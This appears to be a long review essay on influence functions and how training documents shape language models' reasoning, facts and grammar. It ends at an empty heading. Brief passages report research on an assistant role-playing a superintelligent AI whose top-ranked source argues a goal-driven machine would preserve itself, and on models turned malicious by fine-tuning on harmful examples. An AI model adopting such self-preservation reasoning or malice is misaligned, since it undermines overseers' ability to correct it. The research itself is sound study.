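In the smaller model, the average correlation was 0.32 between two slope queries and 0.06 between two factual queries. The average for factual queries was only 0.03 in the larger model. The highest correlations between slope queries were 0.88 in the smaller model and 0.96 in the larger one. The size of these correlations is more informative than their statistical significance, because with 5 million documents even a correlation of 0.0013 has a p-value of about 0.004. A correlation of 0.32 means that the scores for one query account for about a tenth of the variation in the scores for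 the other.

Slope questions also look more alike than factual questions, which could explain the difference. However, the control query that gives the slope as −22 has an average correlation of only 0.05 with the real slope queries, so the word "slope" and the instruction to think step by step aren't enough to produce the effect.

Ruis and colleagues also made a stricter comparison. For each type of query, they found the highest correlation between a query of that type and any no-reasoning query outside it, then counted how many pairs within the type had a higher correlation.

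| Query type | Model | Pairs above the highest outside correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 (73%) |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 (63%) |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7B | 84 of 190 (44%) |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 (18%) |
| Facts | 7B | 5 of 780 (0.6%) |
| Facts | 35B | 0 of 780 |

Linear equations do poorly on this test, with an average correlation of 0.16, while some pairs of control queries reach 0.38. Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial features mainly explain these correlations, and they link the result to the model's weaker grasp of the task. The larger model reached 80 per cent accuracy on linear equations only when x was always positive.

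The layout of the solutions could also explain the correlations for slopes and arithmetic. The control completions can't rule this out because they are mostly short and don't set out a calculation. Two slope solutions by the larger model that differ only in their numbers have a correlation of 0.89. Two by the smaller model that use the same procedure and reach the same answer, but have different line breaks, have a correlation of 0.55. Two factual answers that involve no procedure, that the symbol for gold is "Au" and that the larva of a housefly is a "maggot", have a correlation of 0.63, apparently because both are short sentences ending in a quoted word.

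This is unsurprising given how the scores are calculated. The gradient of a completion is the sum of the gradients of its tokens. If two solutions contain a sentence about substituting values into the formula, that sentence contributes similar terms to both sums, and only the terms for the digits differ much. A document that made the model better at writing textbook-style solutions would therefore score higher for both queries, whether or not it helped with the subtraction.

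Ruis and colleagues observe that the numbers hardly seem to affect the correlations. They suggest that the attention layers, which the calculation treats as fixed, may determine which numbers the model writes. If so, the scan mostly measures influence on the text around the arithmetic. That text includes parts of the procedure, namely the formula and the order of the steps, as well as stock phrases.

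Ruis and colleagues argue that layout can't be the whole explanation, citing two control queries that have a correlation of 0.35 even though their completions are very different. But neither query needs reasoning, so the example shows only that something other than layout or a shared procedure can produce a correlation. A test that separates layout from procedure would need to compare slope solutions written in several layouts with solutions to unrelated problems in the same layouts.

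### Whether influential documents contain the answer

In the second, more direct test of retrieval, Ruis and colleagues looked for the answer to each query in its 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01 per cent of the sample. They ran keyword searches on the top 100 and read the hits. They also had Command R+, a model with about 100 billion parameters, search all 500, and checked what it found. For reasoning queries, they counted an answer even if its steps were in different documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

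The top-ranked documents contained the answer to 55 per cent of the factual queries for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger one. For the question about the tallest mountain, the documents ranked 1, 4, 6 and 7 contain the answer. Some of the answers were in languages other than English, including a Portuguese news item about a 19-year-old who climbed Everest.

For the reasoning queries, Ruis and colleagues report 7.4 per cent in the smaller model and zero in the larger one. The 7.4 per cent doesn't match their count of two answers, since 2 out of 40 is 5 per cent. It would match 2 out of 27, but they don't explain why the denominator would be 27. The gap between reasoning and factual queries is large with either figure.

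An answer's absence from the top 500 documents is evidence against retrieval only if the answer appears elsewhere in the sample. The researchers searched a random part of the 5 million documents and found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic queries, all in documents outside the top 500. They also found one complete answer split between two documents, ranked 896,542 and 4,997,351. The second document is near the bottom of the ranking, so it is among those that most reduce the probability of the solution.

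For slopes and linear equations, the same search found answers to only three steps outside the top 500. This is understandable, since 47 − 28 = 19 is probably much rarer in ordinary text than 5 − 3 = 2. All of the larger model's reasoning queries were of these two types, so the search found few documents containing the answers. The model's result of zero is therefore weak evidence about whether it would favour such a document. The rarity of these calculations still makes retrieval less plausible, unless the full training data, most of which the researchers didn't score, contains many more of them.

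The best evidence against retrieval thus comes from the smaller model's arithmetic. Even there, a document that contains an answer can be influential for another reason. The second-ranked document for (5 − 3) × 12 is a set of worked exercises on the order of operations, one of which involves working out 5 − 3. The same document is in the top 10 for 11 of the 20 arithmetic queries, which suggests the exercises matter more than that one subtraction. By contrast, the trivia list that ranks first for the tallest-mountain query is in the top 10 for 4 of the 40 factual queries.

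### How a slope function resembles a slope solution

For the slope queries, the influential documents include explicit instructions for the calculation. One is a JavaScript function that takes the coordinates of two points and returns the equation of the line through them. After checking whether the line is vertical, it calculates the slope, m, and the intercept, b:

```
const m = (y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1);
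const b = y1 - m * x1;
```

One of the slope queries asks about the line through (94, 62) and (95, 19). The larger model's solution follows the same steps as the function:

| Step | JavaScript function | Model's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the y-coordinates | y2 − y1 | 19 − 62 = −43 |
| Subtract the x-coordinates | x2 − x1 | 95 − 94 = 1 |
| Divide | (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1) | −43 / 1 = −43 |

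The function doesn't contain 94, 62 or −43, so the answer can't have come from it. It could help the model divide the difference in y by the difference in x, and subtract in the same order both times. Reversing the order in only one difference would change the slope's sign, and inverting the fraction would give the slope's reciprocal. Another influential document is a multiple-choice question about the slope of a line through two points, P and Q. Its options include the correct formula and a version with plus signs.

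Documents that show how to calculate a slope, in code or equations, appear in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope queries in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A randomly ranked document would have a 1 in 50,000 chance of appearing there. The same documents recur across queries, and Ruis and colleagues found only 20 different ones, 7 with code and 13 with equations. The smaller model's rankings include 18 of these and the larger model's include 8, so 6 appear in both.

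The evidence is thinner for the other types of problem, for which Ruis and colleagues asked Command R+ to choose labels describing how each of the top 500 documents relates to its query. For arithmetic, Command R+ often chose the label for similar operations on other numbers, which fits the idea of a transferable procedure. For linear equations, it chose the label for solving an equation for a variable in mathematical notation only 2,415 times. It chose the label for containing equations without solving them 13,434 times, and unsolved equations can show a model what equations look like but not how to isolate x.

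These labels are also rough. Command R+ applied the label for step-by-step reasoning to almost every document, so the researchers discarded it.

### Code at both ends of the ranking

Ruis and colleagues compared each source's share of the influential documents with its share of the pretraining data. For reasoning queries, the main text of their paper describes StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, as about ten times over-represented near the top of the rankings. The appendix gives much higher figures for the top 50 documents, at 50 times for the smaller model and 62 times for the larger one. Other code is about twice as common as expected for reasoning queries between ranks 5,000 and 50,000, compared with half as common as expected for factual queries. Wikipedia is 5 to 6 times over-represented in the top 50 for factual queries.

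The top and bottom of the ranking contain almost the same mix of sources. Code is unusually common both among the documents that make the solutions more likely and among those that make them less likely, so its frequency at the top is not clear evidence that models learn procedures from code. Large gradients could give code large scores of either sign, although dividing by the length of the gradient should have removed most of that effect. Ruis and colleagues leave open which kinds of code help and which hurt.

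Code and StackExchange are also over-represented for the reasoning controls, which need no calculation, so their high rankings don't show whether the model is solving a problem or writing text that looks like a solution. Experiments that pretrain models with and without code give more direct evidence that code improves reasoning, and Ruis and colleagues cite such work to support their finding. The slope functions are more specific evidence than the source counts because their content matches the steps of the solution.

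### How much each document contributes

If reasoning draws a little on many documents, individual influence scores should be lower for reasoning than for facts. Ruis and colleagues added up the positive scores per nat from the top of each ranking downwards. At any point in the ranking, the total was higher for most factual queries than for the reasoning queries, and it varied more among factual queries. The difference was larger in the 35-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one. This was also true when they compared only the queries given to both models, so the more obscure questions given to the larger model don't explain it.

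The researchers interpret the low totals as a sign that the models depend less on any single document when they reason. They attribute the variation between factual queries to chance, since a random sample may or may not include the few documents that state an obscure fact.

However, both sets of control queries also had higher and more variable influence per nat than the reasoning queries. The factual controls don't require the model to recall any facts from training. One describes a fictional planet and the height of its tallest mountain, then asks for the mountain's name and height. High influence per nat therefore can't be specific to recalling facts from training. The normalisation may be partly responsible, because a completion that repeats the prompt is easy to predict and carries few nats, and dividing by fewer nats gives a higher score.

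The way influence is distributed within a ranking also went against expectations. Near the top, influence follows a power law, which means that the score at rank r is proportional to r raised to a negative exponent, α. The more negative α is, the more the influence is concentrated in the first few documents. Retrieval should make the distribution steeper for facts, but in the larger model it was steeper for reasoning:

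| | Reasoning queries | Factual queries |
|---|---|---|
| 35B, correct answers | −0.36 | −0.32 |
| 35B, incorrect answers | −0.38 | −0.34 |
| 7B, correct answers | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| 7B, incorrect answers | −0.33 | −0.34 |

The differences are small. With an exponent of −0.36, the document at rank 100 has 19 per cent of the top document's influence, and with −0.32 it has 23 per cent. But the result is evidence against the idea that reasoning draws evenly on a broad set of documents while recall depends on a few. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to be trained on a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread influence on a factual answer over the many documents that repeat the fact.

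Ruis and colleagues also consider noise as a possible explanation for the difference. In the larger model, the query with the steepest distribution asks for the slope of the line through (41, 23) and (18, 92). Its most influential document is a page about when a lunar eclipse in 1946 was visible from an island in Kiribati. No other query had an unrelated document in first place, but seemingly irrelevant documents were more common throughout the larger model's rankings than in the smaller model's. They point out that noise alone would not easily explain the difference, because it should affect factual queries as well.

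### Mathematics, programming and model size

Grosse and colleagues had already studied a mathematics query, math_clips, and a programming query, binary_search. They found that influence becomes more abstract in larger models, and the slope function fits this finding because it uses the same method as the solution but none of the same numbers. They based the finding on reading the most influential documents for individual queries, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

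Ruis and colleagues could correlate the influence scores of their smaller and larger models because both had the same training data and shared 36 prompts. The correlation for the same prompt averaged 0.02, or 0.03 for the slope prompts alone. The highest was 0.19, for a question about the capital of Belgium, even though both models gave the same answer. They take this as further evidence that larger models draw on different documents than smaller ones.

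A ranking from one model is limited evidence of a document's value in general. Six slope documents reached the top 100 in both models, so there is some agreement on the most relevant text. There is almost none over the full 5 million documents, so a developer choosing pretraining data for a new model couldn't assume that the scores would carry over.

Ruis and colleagues suggest that if models learn procedures, developers don't need to include every possible calculation in the pretraining data and could concentrate on good demonstrations of a wide range of methods. But the correlations they measured were limited to problems of the same type. Slope queries correlated little with arithmetic or linear-equation queries, so the study doesn't show that learning one procedure helps with another.

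### Social and scientific reasoning in OLMo3-7B

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of analysis from single documents to regions of the training data. The version accepted for the 2026 COLM conference on language modelling is titled *Capability Provenance in Language Models*. They studied OLMo3-7B, whose training data is public, and averaged scores over groups of documents because they consider individual scores too noisy to interpret.

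Classifiers sorted the web pages and scanned documents in the pretraining data into 24 topics, such as literature or software development, and 24 formats, such as question-and-answer forum or documentation, for a total of 576 groups. The researchers sampled up to 10,000 documents from each group, which gave 5.68 million documents and 10.5 billion tokens. They scored the documents with TrackStar instead of EK-FAC. As in the study by Ruis and colleagues, the document gradients came from the base model and the query gradients from a fine-tuned one.

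The queries came from four multiple-choice tests. The researchers used SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge, which asks about science, to represent reasoning. They used sections of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, to represent knowledge of the social sciences and of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). For each test, they averaged each group's influence over all questions and expressed the average in standard deviations from the mean of the 576 groups.

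Across the 576 groups, the influence rankings for scientific reasoning and both kinds of knowledge were very similar, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.86, although a figure caption in the June version of the paper gives 0.53 as the lower end. Technical documentation was the most influential format for all three. SocialIQA, the other reasoning test, had correlations of only 0.06, 0.09 and 0.22 with them. These results don't support a general split between the text behind reasoning and the text behind knowledge, because the scientific reasoning ranking was much closer to the knowledge rankings than to SocialIQA's.

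One group of documents, which the classifiers labelled as literature in topic and customer support in format, lies 16 standard deviations above the mean for SocialIQA. Since the squares of the 576 values must add up to 576, this group alone accounts for 256/576, or 44 per cent, of the variation. Its influence on the other tests is negative. Leaving it out would raise SocialIQA's correlations with them to roughly 0.35 to 0.37, still far below 0.76, so the difference between SocialIQA and the other tests doesn't depend on this group.

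Matlin and colleagues did find a difference between reasoning and knowledge when they compared each group's influence on questions the model answered correctly with its influence on questions it got wrong. The same literature and customer-support group was most associated with correct answers on both reasoning tests and with wrong answers on both knowledge tests. Ai2, the institute that develops the OLMo models, suggests that dialogue-rich writing may help with reasoning in ways that go beyond teaching a model about social situations.

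To test the scores, the researchers had the base model unlearn selected documents. Unlearning is additional training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen text while trying to preserve its other abilities. In each topic, they compared unlearning the most influential documents with unlearning random documents from the same topic. If the scores identify text that supports an ability, the influential documents should cause a larger drop in accuracy. Matlin and colleagues report the median extra drop over 72 comparisons, made up of 24 topics with 3 random seeds each:

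| Test | Extra drop in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 percentage points | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The prediction held clearly for social reasoning. For scientific reasoning, tested with ARC-Challenge, the effect was reversed, with random documents doing slightly more damage than the influential ones. The experiment therefore supports the scores for social reasoning, the kind least like mathematics, but not for scientific reasoning.

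The study doesn't directly test the findings on mathematical procedures. Because its classifiers were designed for web text, it left code, arXiv papers and dedicated mathematics data out of the 576 groups, though Ruis and colleagues had found those kinds of source over-represented for reasoning. The study's queries were also multiple-choice, so there were no written solution steps for a document to influence. The researchers are repeating the analysis on two other models, but the results are pending.

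### Longer chains of reasoning

The problems in the study by Ruis and colleagues take only a few steps to solve, and the completions go straight to the answer. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to write much longer solutions, in which they try several approaches, check intermediate results and correct mistakes. The study's Command R models predate this training, and a scan of slope calculations can't show where the newer behaviors come from. Two studies from 2025 approach that question in different ways.

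*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applies influence functions to supervised fine-tuning examples. Difficult mathematics problems and easy coding problems were the most useful for improving performance in the other domain, which suggests that some skill transfers between mathematics and programming during fine-tuning. Within long solutions, passages that explore alternatives consistently helped, although earlier work had treated them as overthinking. Like the two large pretraining studies, the paper treats the attention layers as fixed. It doesn't trace the same abilities back to pretraining, so it can't show whether the examples taught the model to explore alternatives or strengthened an existing tendency.

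*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) looks in pretraining text for the origin of reasoning habits such as self-correction. The researchers had GPT-4o write phrases that solvers typically use when they notice a mistake, then searched for similar wording in OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages often used in pretraining. They found many matches in forum threads where several people propose approaches, point out errors and revise their answers. A single model's long solutions may therefore originate in conversations between people. But the search shows resemblance, not influence, and forum threads are common in OpenWebMath, so many of the matches would come from them anyway.

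## Retraining experiments that test influence scores

The direct way to test an influence score is to change the training data, retrain the model and measure the difference. Grosse and colleagues instead compared their scores with the PBRF. Retraining a model of 35 or 52 billion parameters is far too expensive, so the existing experiments use much smaller models or remove only fine-tuning data.

### Removing influential fine-tuning examples

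Ruis and colleagues ran a test of this kind to support their scan. They wanted to know whether their influence scores were also related to accuracy. Influence functions can't target accuracy directly because it changes abruptly between right and wrong, so it has no useful gradient.

They fine-tuned a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters on 8,000 questions from DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset whose answers often require subtraction or counting. Next, they scored every training example for its influence on 50 validation questions, removed the highest-scoring examples, fine-tuned the original model again and measured its accuracy on the same 50 questions. For comparison, they removed equally many examples at random, or those with the highest dot product between raw gradients. They did the same with 10,000 examples from RACE, a multiple-choice reading test. Each figure is the average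 accuracy of five training runs:

| Examples removed | Chosen at random | Chosen by dot product | Chosen by influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, 500 | 61% | 55% | 51% |
| DROP, 1,000 | 60% | 49% | 50% |
| DROP, 1,500 | 56% | 44% | 40% |
| DROP, 2,000 | 57% | 43% | 38% |
| RACE, 1,000 | 85% | 84% | 80% |
| RACE, 1,500 | 83% | 78% | 76% |
| RACE, 2,000 | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| RACE, 2,500 | 81% | 79% | 74% |

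On DROP, removing influential examples lowered accuracy by 10 to 19 percentage points more than removing random ones, so the scores pick out examples that matter for accuracy. The evidence for the curvature correction is weaker, because influence outperformed the dot product by at most 6 points on either dataset, which is three questions out of 50. Ruis and colleagues suggest that the gap is small because they trained for only one pass over the data, and curvature becomes more important as training goes on.

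Their experiment with GPT-2 small fits this explanation. They fine-tuned it for three passes on Wikipedia text and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. Perplexity was 22.15 after removing 300 random documents, 22.45 after removing 300 chosen by the dot product, and 23.05 after removing 300 chosen by influence. The increase over random removal was therefore 0.90 with the curvature correction and 0.30 without it.

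A companion experiment is harder to interpret. Ruis and colleagues describe it as removing the documents with the most negative influence, but perplexity fell even when they chose documents at random, from 27.40 for 50 documents to 24.85 for 300. Removing more training data at random shouldn't lower perplexity. The results make sense if 50 and 300 are the numbers of documents kept, and the figure's caption mentions retaining the most influential ones. On that reading, training on the 50 top-scoring documents gave lower perplexity (25.96) than training on 50 random ones (27.40).

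None of these experiments tests influence scores on pretraining data. The DROP examples all have the same format and kind of task as the validation questions, so the scores only had to identify the most useful of 8,000 relevant examples. A scan of pretraining data has to find a document such as a slope function among novels, news and text about lunar eclipses. Ruis and colleagues also removed up to a quarter of the DROP data at once, whereas a score estimates the effect of a single document. They mention repeating the experiment on pretraining data as future work and expect it to be extremely expensive.

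### Training with and without a grammatical pattern

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence scores for pretraining data, using models small enough to train repeatedly. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, then trained a full model on all the training sentences and a filtered model on only those without the property. If the full model gets a test item right and the filtered model gets it wrong, the removed sentences probably taught the full model to handle that item. A good influence score should rank those sentences near the top.

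The models were GPT-2 small and medium, trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The grammatical test items were minimal pairs, meaning two sentences that differ only in whether they follow a rule. There were four patterns:

- quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", but not "There are all cars")
- reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself", but not "herself")
- word order in questions ("Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?")
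- words that need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore", but not "I'm playing anymore")

For each pair, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked 5 million training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. The subtraction cancels the influence of whatever the two sentences share.

In the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, up to 86 per cent of the top ten sentences contained the pattern for quantifiers after "there". The share was at most 51 per cent for questions and negation-dependent words, and 30 per cent for reflexives.

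The best ranking result, 86 per cent, is less impressive than it looks because it comes from quantifiers, the pattern that depended least on the removed sentences. In the models trained on the most data, filtering pushed accuracy down to chance or below for the other three patterns, but not for quantifiers. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some sentences and that the pattern is easy to learn anyway. For the ranking, however, they used only the test items that the filtered model got wrong.

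The 30 per cent figure for reflexives may understate how many of the top sentences were relevant, because many of the others had a related structure. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "the boy". Reflexives made up a larger share of the top sentences for models trained on less data, so models trained on more data seem to have learned more from indirect evidence of this kind.

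As a baseline, the researchers used BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that scores a text by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. For reflexives, 100 per cent of BM25's top ten results matched the pattern, which is unsurprising because a search for "himself" returns sentences that contain that word. BM25 equalled the best influence method on questions and did worse on the other two patterns.

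The influence rankings also tended to match the specific instance of the pattern in the query. For reflexives and questions, fewer than 3 per cent of the top sentences containing the pattern used a different instance from the query. The figure was 11 per cent for quantifiers and about 30 per cent for negation-dependent words. For these words, a query with "at all" sometimes brought up a sentence with "anymore" or "ever".

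Sindlinger and colleagues' ranking reliably surfaced reflexives and negation-dependent words only when they subtracted each training sentence's influence on the incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one. Both large scans rank documents without this subtraction, because a reply about shutdown or a solved slope problem has no ready-made incorrect version to compare it with.

K-FAC gave the best rankings for all four patterns, and comparing gradients without curvature gave the worst. The researchers left out the eigenvalue correction that turns K-FAC into EK-FAC because they saw no clear benefit from it. They trained only one architecture, with a single random seed, and their largest training set was about 800 times smaller than OLMo-2-32B's.

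### Removing sentences that lack the pattern

If sentences without a grammatical pattern can help a model learn it, removing those sentences should make the model learn it less well. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested this for 15 patterns. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and used EK-FAC to score every sentence for its effect on the models' preferences in minimal pairs. They used hand-written rules to discard the sentences that contain the pattern being tested. They then removed the 60,000 highest-scoring remaining sentences, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus, and retrained the models.

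The researchers trained each new model from the same random starting parameters as its original, with the remaining data in the same order. They measured accuracy on minimal pairs that they hadn't used for scoring. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than the control did for every pattern in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked as most similar in vocabulary had a smaller effect, as did removing 60,000 sentences that contain the pattern itself. The latter test was possible only for the five patterns with enough such sentences.

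Removing the sentences selected for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on each of the other patterns by a median of only 0.3 points. This rules out the possibility that the selected sentences were simply good for learning English in general.

The result changes how to read the top-ten shares in the previous experiment, since a sentence that lacks the pattern may still be one of its causes. But some of this indirect evidence closely resembles the pattern. One test item concerns reflexives whose subject includes a relative clause, as in "a lot of patients who can sell some couch". An influential sentence for this pattern, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", is a simpler case of the same rule, with the reflexive and its subject but no relative clause.

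The largest drops also tended to be on patterns that the models had barely learned. Accuracy on one such pattern was only 31 per cent before any removal. Dai and colleagues add that their experiment validates the selection of a large group but doesn't show that scores predict how much a removal will matter. The experiment required training 270 models and about 5,700 hours of GPU time, which is why such tests stay small.

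### Facts and the documents that state them

Facts are harder to trace than grammar. To study them, Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested it on facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the right answer first under three different phrasings. The model had learned 20.5 per cent (about 660) of the 3,221 facts whose two entities appear together at least ten times in the corpus.

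They then removed the sentences that name both entities of a learned fact. For less common entities, they also removed the sentences that name just one. The model trained on the filtered data lost only 261 of the facts and retained about 400, even though the filtering had removed nearly every sentence that could have stated them.

Overall accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points, or about 100 facts, so the filtered model must also have gained about 160 facts that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to competition between answers. With fewer mentions of Warsaw in its training data, a model can correctly answer Prague instead when asked for the capital of the Czech Republic. But the two models were also trained on their data in different orders, and one pair of runs isn't enough to distinguish the effect of competition from chance. If chance produced some of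 the gains, it probably also produced some of the losses, on facts that didn't depend on the removed sentences.

For the facts that the filtered model lost, at most 26 per cent of the top-ten sentences named both entities. In a similar experiment on Common Corpus, a collection of freely licensed text, the share was at most 35 per cent, but this figure is based on only 52 facts. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 19 per cent of the top sentences named both entities and 66 per cent named only one. Many were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to dividing scores by gradient length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Ruis and colleagues also divided by gradient length, but all their documents had 512 tokens, so fragments had no such advantage.

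Influence scores aren't necessarily wrong when few of the top-ranked passages state the fact in question. A sentence that mentions only Paris might still help a model answer questions about France, by making "Paris" a more likely answer in general. TrackStar was worse than keyword search at finding passages that state a fact, but did better in Chang and colleagues' one-step training test.

The one-step test measures only what a passage adds to a finished model. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) that text which helped form an ability may add little once the model has it. A passage that taught the model a fact early in pretraining could therefore score poorly on this test.

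An older experiment is harder to reconcile with influence scores. As Sindlinger and colleagues report, Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts it didn't already know, so the examples stating those facts very probably caused its answers. BM25 still found these examples better than TracIn did, a method that compares gradients without correcting for curvature. In Sindlinger and colleagues' own experiment, BM25 did worse than influence on facts, but only because subtracting the incorrect sentence left it with little more than the name of the answer. BM25 improved substantially when it ranked for the correct sentence alone.

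### Word order, wording and theme

Grosse and colleagues noticed that the most influential documents for "The first President of the United States was George Washington" nearly always mention the office before the name. To test whether the order mattered, they wrote training sequences about a fictional country and measured their influence on the completion "Zorald Pfaff" for the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was".

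Sequences that reworded the statement kept their influence as long as the name came last. Without the name, influence fell almost to zero. When the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", influence was much lower, and deleting the rest of the sentence made no further difference. All the remaining influence came from the name itself, not from its connection to the office. A second fictional example, about the composition of a substance called gleem, gave the same result.

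The effect also appeared in translation. For an English-to-Mandarin translation query, Grosse and colleagues put the Mandarin before the English in influential documents. This lowered one document's influence score from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 that the Mandarin text scored alone.

They suggest that a transformer represents words it has already read in its lower layers and works out the words it is about to predict in its upper layers. If so, training on a name as input would change different parameters than training on it as a prediction. They also warn that influence functions describe small changes around the final parameters, so real training might connect the two orders in ways the scores can't show.

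Sindlinger and colleagues cite Grosse and colleagues for the view that surface features rather than meaning drive influence. This view fits Grosse and colleagues' word-order result and their results for the smallest model, but not the thematic matches they found in the 52-billion-parameter model. Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge the effect of scale in their discussion of limitations, and their models are smaller than any that Grosse and colleagues scanned.

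Even in the largest model, a single score combines influence from shared ideas with influence from shared wording. Grosse and colleagues recalculated the scores for a reply in which the assistant plays a superintelligent AI, using only a third of the layers at a time. The top document for the middle layers was an essay on why a machine with a goal would want to preserve its own existence, while the top document for the upper layers was a business management text that shares the phrase "to survive and thrive" with the reply.

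### Scoring a trait instead of a completion

Researchers usually care about a trait, such as flattery or malice, that could appear in many sentences. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that scoring influence on a single completion favours training examples that resemble its wording and syntax. Sindlinger and colleagues say the ranking therefore favours examples tied to generic concepts in the query over examples of the trait.

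Concept Influence replaces the log-probability of the completion with the strength of the trait inside the model. Earlier work found directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as "evil". If v is such a direction and a(x) is the model's activation at one layer for an input x, the trait's strength is the dot product of v and a(x). The method uses the gradient of this dot product as the query gradient and leaves the rest of the influence calculation unchanged.

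Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each a mixture of harmless and harmful examples, such as good and bad medical advice. Training on such narrow data can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. They removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained the model, and had another language model rate how evil its answers were. Removing examples by standard influence scores lowered the rating, and using Concept Influence lowered it further on all four datasets. An approximation that only compares each example's activation with v was about 20 times faster than influence functions and often worked nearly as well. These were again fine-tuning experiments, and half of the examples were deliberately harmful.

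Coalson and colleagues found something similar in pretraining, in an experiment that Matlin and colleagues discuss. Coalson's group used EK-FAC to find the documents behind toxic text from a 160-million-parameter model trained on 1 billion tokens. Leaving out the highest-scoring 10 per cent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Leaving out half of the documents reduced it by 33 per cent but made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. Some documents scored highly because they shared function words with the queries, or because they contained a few unusual tokens in otherwise harmless text.

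Coalson and colleagues then subtracted the gradient of non-toxic text from the query gradient and, instead of deleting documents, penalised about 2 per cent of the tokens during training. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its earlier level. Because they changed both the scores and the treatment of the data, the improvement can't be credited to the subtraction alone. But the failure of the original ranking is the most direct evidence against taking document scores for a single behaviour at face value, since that test used pretraining data and the same estimator as both large scans.

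### Random variation and disagreement between methods

Retraining results are noisy even when the influence scores are right. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) for the finding that the leave-one-out effect is highly sensitive to randomness in training.

To account for variation between training runs, Ruis and colleagues averaged five runs for each figure, while Dai and colleagues kept the starting parameters and data order fixed so that only the missing sentences could make a difference. The models in the large scans each went through pretraining once, so neither method is available for them, and their rankings describe those particular runs. Ruis and colleagues found almost no correlation between the rankings of their smaller and larger models and attributed this to model size, but some of the difference may be variation that two models of the same size would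 also show.

Kowal and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Li and colleagues examined whether influence functions work on large language models and found that high scores can go with negligible changes in the meaning of the output. The DROP results show that the changes aren't always negligible, at least for hundreds of examples at a time.

The choice of method adds further uncertainty. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 ways of scoring training examples, based on gradients, internal activations, separate text-embedding models or shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned each of seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five datasets, then scored 1,000 random examples for each combination of model and dataset.

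Methods based on different kinds of information agreed little. More surprisingly, plain gradient similarity and its curvature-corrected version had a negligible rank correlation. Yet the difference between two examples' scores under one of these two methods predicted well which example the other would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual examples without agreeing on the full ranking.

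That conclusion may be too favorable. They fitted a separate prediction rule for each test item, which can capture a reversed relationship as easily as a direct one. Good prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that two methods rank the same examples highest. The study involved no retraining, so it can't show which method is right, but it suggests that scanning with plain gradient similarity could have given researchers in the two main studies quite different documents to read.

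### Training on abstract procedures

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, changed the training data without using influence scores. Their procedural data is the output of simple algorithms, such as balanced strings of brackets or a random list followed by the same list sorted, and contains no explanations or mathematics that a person would recognise. Ruis and colleagues use "procedural" differently, for documents that demonstrate a calculation, as the JavaScript slope function does. The title *Procedural Pretraining* can therefore wrongly suggest a test of the claim that models learn to reason from procedural knowledge in that sense.

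They trained models on a small amount of this data before ordinary pretraining. Adding as little as 0.1 to 0.3 per cent more tokens in this way improved later learning of natural language, code and simple mathematics in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. The models reached the same loss with 55 per cent of the usual language data, 67 per cent of the code and 86 per cent of the mathematics. In tests on small models, shuffling the sequences removed the benefit, so the benefit came from the sequences' structure.

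This supports the broad idea that text can teach a skill without containing the answers, but it doesn't show that code for calculating slopes teaches models to calculate them. It also suggests that the two large scans may miss a good deal because they treat attention as fixed. In the small models, the attention layers carried most of the useful structure and also mattered more for learning code.

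### Consequences for the findings on reasoning and self-description

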